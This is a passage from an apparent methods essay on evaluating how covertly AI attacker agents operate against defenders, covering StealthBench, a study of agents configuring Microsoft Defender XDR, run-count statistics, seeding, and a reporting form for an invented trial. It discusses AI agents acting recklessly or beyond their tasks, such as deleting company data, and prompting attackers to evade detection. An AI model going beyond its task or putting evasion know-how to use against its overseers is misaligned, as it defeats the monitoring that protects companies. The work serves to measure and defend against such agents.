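According to Help Net Security, the models on Zero Energy received only their objective. An attacker with such instructions has little reason to be quiet. If evaluators ran a defender against it, the score would measure how noticeable the attacker is when nobody has asked it to hide.

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) measured such habits in eight models. Its 14 small tasks are built from mistakes that AI agents had made while looking for weaknesses in real companies' systems. Each task has a careful solution and a reckless one, and the instructions don't favour either. Every model tried every task five times. No model both solved the task and behaved carefully in more than 54% of runs.

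The benchmark provides useful evidence about an attacker's habits, but it has no defender. Three language models read the full record of each run and vote on whether the attacker was careful. They see every command, which a security team would not, and they penalise some conduct, such as deleting a company's data to prove access, even if no one would have noticed it. Dawson and Wood have not yet checked the votes against the judgements of human experts. An unreadable answer from a model counts as a vote against the attacker, so it can only lower the scores.

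Evaluators should measure the model's habits if they are worried about an agent that goes beyond its task without trying to hide. If they are worried about a criminal using the model, they need to know how covert it can be at its best. In that case, they should tell the attacker that a defender may be watching and that an alarm before it reaches the goal counts as failure. The attacker also needs enough time and budget for caution to be worthwhile. These instructions should be identical in all three conditions, or a change in the attacker's behaviour could be mistaken for an effect of the defender.

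Even so, the result is only a lower bound on what the model could do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instructed their attacker to be stealthy, but it was noisy, and they leave open whether instructions alone can produce realistic evasion. The model may lack the skill, or it may have put progress ahead of stealth. A low S therefore supports only the claim that this model, with these instructions, did not stay hidden from this defender. A high S from an attacker that knew only its goal is more worrying than the same S from one given every encouragement to hide, because the first could probably do better.

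Trying several sets of instructions gives a better estimate of how covert the AI system can be, but the highest-scoring set then needs fresh runs, because picking the highest score favors lucky results. Suppose evaluators try five sets for ten runs each, and the true S is 30% with every set. The highest of the five results will average 47%.

Evaluators should also state whether the model's safeguards were on, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) does.

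### Nine days with a commercial product

The June 2026 study by Prinos and Brush shows how hard it is to hold a commercial defender fixed. Their lab had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine across three domains. Each of NodeZero's attacks took one to two hours. Between attacks, an AI agent read both sides' records and chose which protections in Microsoft Defender XDR to switch on. The researchers compared two such agents, one running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco. In each of four paired experiments, both agents started from the results of the same attack. Over nine days, NodeZero ran these four starting attacks and 16 more after the agents had chosen settings.

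The study is about agents that configure a defence, but its three lessons also apply to covertness trials. One is that the product's telemetry is made for analysts, and its hourly reports don't show an evaluator when each detection happened. For the two protections that the researchers examined most closely, no recorded block fell within a minute of a matching attack action, and the typical gap was 8 to 24 minutes. A strict matching rule would have credited these protections with no detections, although one of them apparently did block some of NodeZero's programs. The product's record also omitted 2 of the 15 interventions visible from the attacker's side.

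Evaluators must also separate the agent's actions from the product's own. Defender XDR's automatic responses produced most of the blocks. The protections that the agents had chosen produced 1.8% of blocks in the Claude trials and 0.7% in the Cisco trials. The Cisco trials had 3,134 blocks in total and the Claude trials had 1,624, but six of the eight trials ended with the same three protections selected, so the difference came mostly from the product. Crediting the agents with every block would make the Cisco model look almost twice as good a defender as Claude.

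Evaluators could switch off the product's automatic responses to measure the agent's contribution alone. But full automation is the default, so the result might not apply to companies that keep the default settings. Prinos and Brush suggest reporting the contributions of the agent and the automatic responses side by side, which seems right.

Third, the product's behaviour can change during the evaluation. The researchers had switched off protection that relies on Microsoft's cloud, because Microsoft can update it at any time. Even so, the number of automatic blocks jumped from one starting attack to another, perhaps partly because of leftover alerts, and the product began to use new kinds of block. It also blocked essentially only the account from which NodeZero began to spread, so a different starting account might have given different results. Nobody outside Microsoft can see how the product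 makes these decisions.

Using the same version of a commercial product throughout a covertness trial is therefore not enough to keep its behavior the same. Reference attacks mixed in with the scored runs would at least reveal a change. The lab also had no interactive users, so the study doesn't show how often the product would raise false alarms in an office. Its lessons come from only one attacker, one product and one small network.

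### How many runs

Suppose a defender never detects the attacker in n runs. If its true detection rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, none with a detection | Detection rate could still be as high as | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $840 |
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $5,040 |
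| 59 | just under 5% | $9,912 |
| 299 | just under 1% | $50,232 |

The costs use GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy. Ten runs without a detection are compatible with a defender that catches the attacker a quarter of the time. The same formula also gives a lower bound on success rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs show, at the same confidence, only that its success rate on that range is at least 78%.

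To show that the detection rate is below 5%, evaluators need 59 runs if none is detected, but 93 if one is. They should choose the number of runs in advance, because if they restart the count after every detection, they will eventually get 59 undetected runs in a row from almost any attacker.

### New seeds for both sides

These bounds assume that the runs are independent. Both sides usually make some random choices, which a program generates from a starting number called a seed. If the defender's seed is the same in every run, the defender may inspect the attacker's first machine early every time, or never inspect it. If the attacker's seed is fixed, every run may repeat much the same attack. Changing only one seed between runs therefore makes 59 runs look like more evidence than they are.

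Suppose evaluators use 6 seeds and make 10 runs with each, and the results of runs that share a seed have a correlation of 0.3. With m runs per seed and correlation ρ, the effective number of runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 16.

If none of the 60 runs contains a detection, the upper bound is then roughly 17% instead of 5%. Software can cause this problem unnoticed. Rice and colleagues found that when KEEP's copy of the CAGE 4 evaluation program divides the work among 12 parallel processes, it runs at most 12 distinct episodes, however many the user requests.

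Leaving the seeds unset avoids the repetition, but then nobody can reproduce a run. It is better to give the network, the attacker and the defender each a new seed for every run and record all three. If a company runs the model on its own servers and doesn't let users set a seed, evaluators can only repeat the runs and save everything the models output.

Evaluators comparing two attackers can use the same list of network seeds for both, so that neither gets easier networks. This helped only modestly in CAGE 4, where the defender's random choices mattered more than the network. Rice and colleagues also recommend comparing a system with itself. Two sets of runs by the same KEEP policy on the same 100 networks differed by up to 14.9 points. A difference of that size between two attackers would be weak evidence that either is better.

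### A reporting form

Rice and colleagues end their audit with a list of five things to disclose: the exact software tested, the sampling and spread, the criterion and scenario, the adversary, and how the evaluators counted actions. They examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results, and none stated all of the first four. Some gaps are easy to miss because different kinds of spread are written with the same ± sign. Masukawa and colleagues give a spread of 1.42 points for KEEP, while other tables give spreads more than ten times larger for CAGE 4 defenders. The smaller figure is the spread among the averages of three long evaluations, and the larger ones are spreads among single episodes.

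The list was written for tests of defenders, so for a covertness test it needs four more entries and has to cover the identity of both the intruding AI system and the defender. The form below includes these additions, filled in for the invented trial.

| Entry | Invented trial |
|---|---|
| Software | Attacker's model version, with safeguards off; defender's stored model, instructions and rules, with a digital fingerprint of each file |
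| Sampling and spread | 60 recorded runs, with new seeds for the network and both sides; S = 57%, 95% interval 44% to 69% |
| Criterion and scenario | Copy one file within six hours, starting from an employee's login; goal rates of 90%, 86% and 65% in the three conditions |
| Opponents and instructions | Attacker knows that a defender may be watching and that an early alarm means failure; defender has a 30-minute head start, for reading only |
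| Counting | Attacker's actions from its own command log; an alarm counts if it names the right machine and behaviour |
| False-alarm rate | 12 in 30 days without an attacker, or a 9.5% chance in a six-hour run; 99% of users' requests succeed |
| Sensitivity | Detects 98% of loud, 65% of medium and 15% of quiet reference attacks before they reach their goal |
| Held-out results | Detects 30% (12 of 40 runs) of a medium attack that nobody used in developing the defender |
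| Censored runs | Power failures ended 2 of the 60; S is 55% if both would have failed and 58% if both would have succeeded |

Omitting the entry on censored runs would do little harm here, because those runs could change S by only a few points. Omitting the attacker's instructions would be worse, because readers couldn't tell whether 57% reflects the attacker's usual behavior or an attempt to hide. The false-alarm rate matters most when readers compare this trial with another laboratory's, because a different alarm threshold could account for the whole difference in S.

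In this trial, omitting the held-out results would mislead readers more than omitting any other entry. Of the 50 recorded runs in which the attacker reached its goal, the defender detected it beforehand in 17 (34%). The defender detects medium reference attacks 65% of the time, but it detects an equally visible held-out attack, which is new to it, only 30% of the time. The attacker under test is also new to the defender, so a 34% detection rate means it is about as noticeable as an ordinary medium attack. A reader given only the 65% figure for comparison would conclude that the attacker is much more covert than that.
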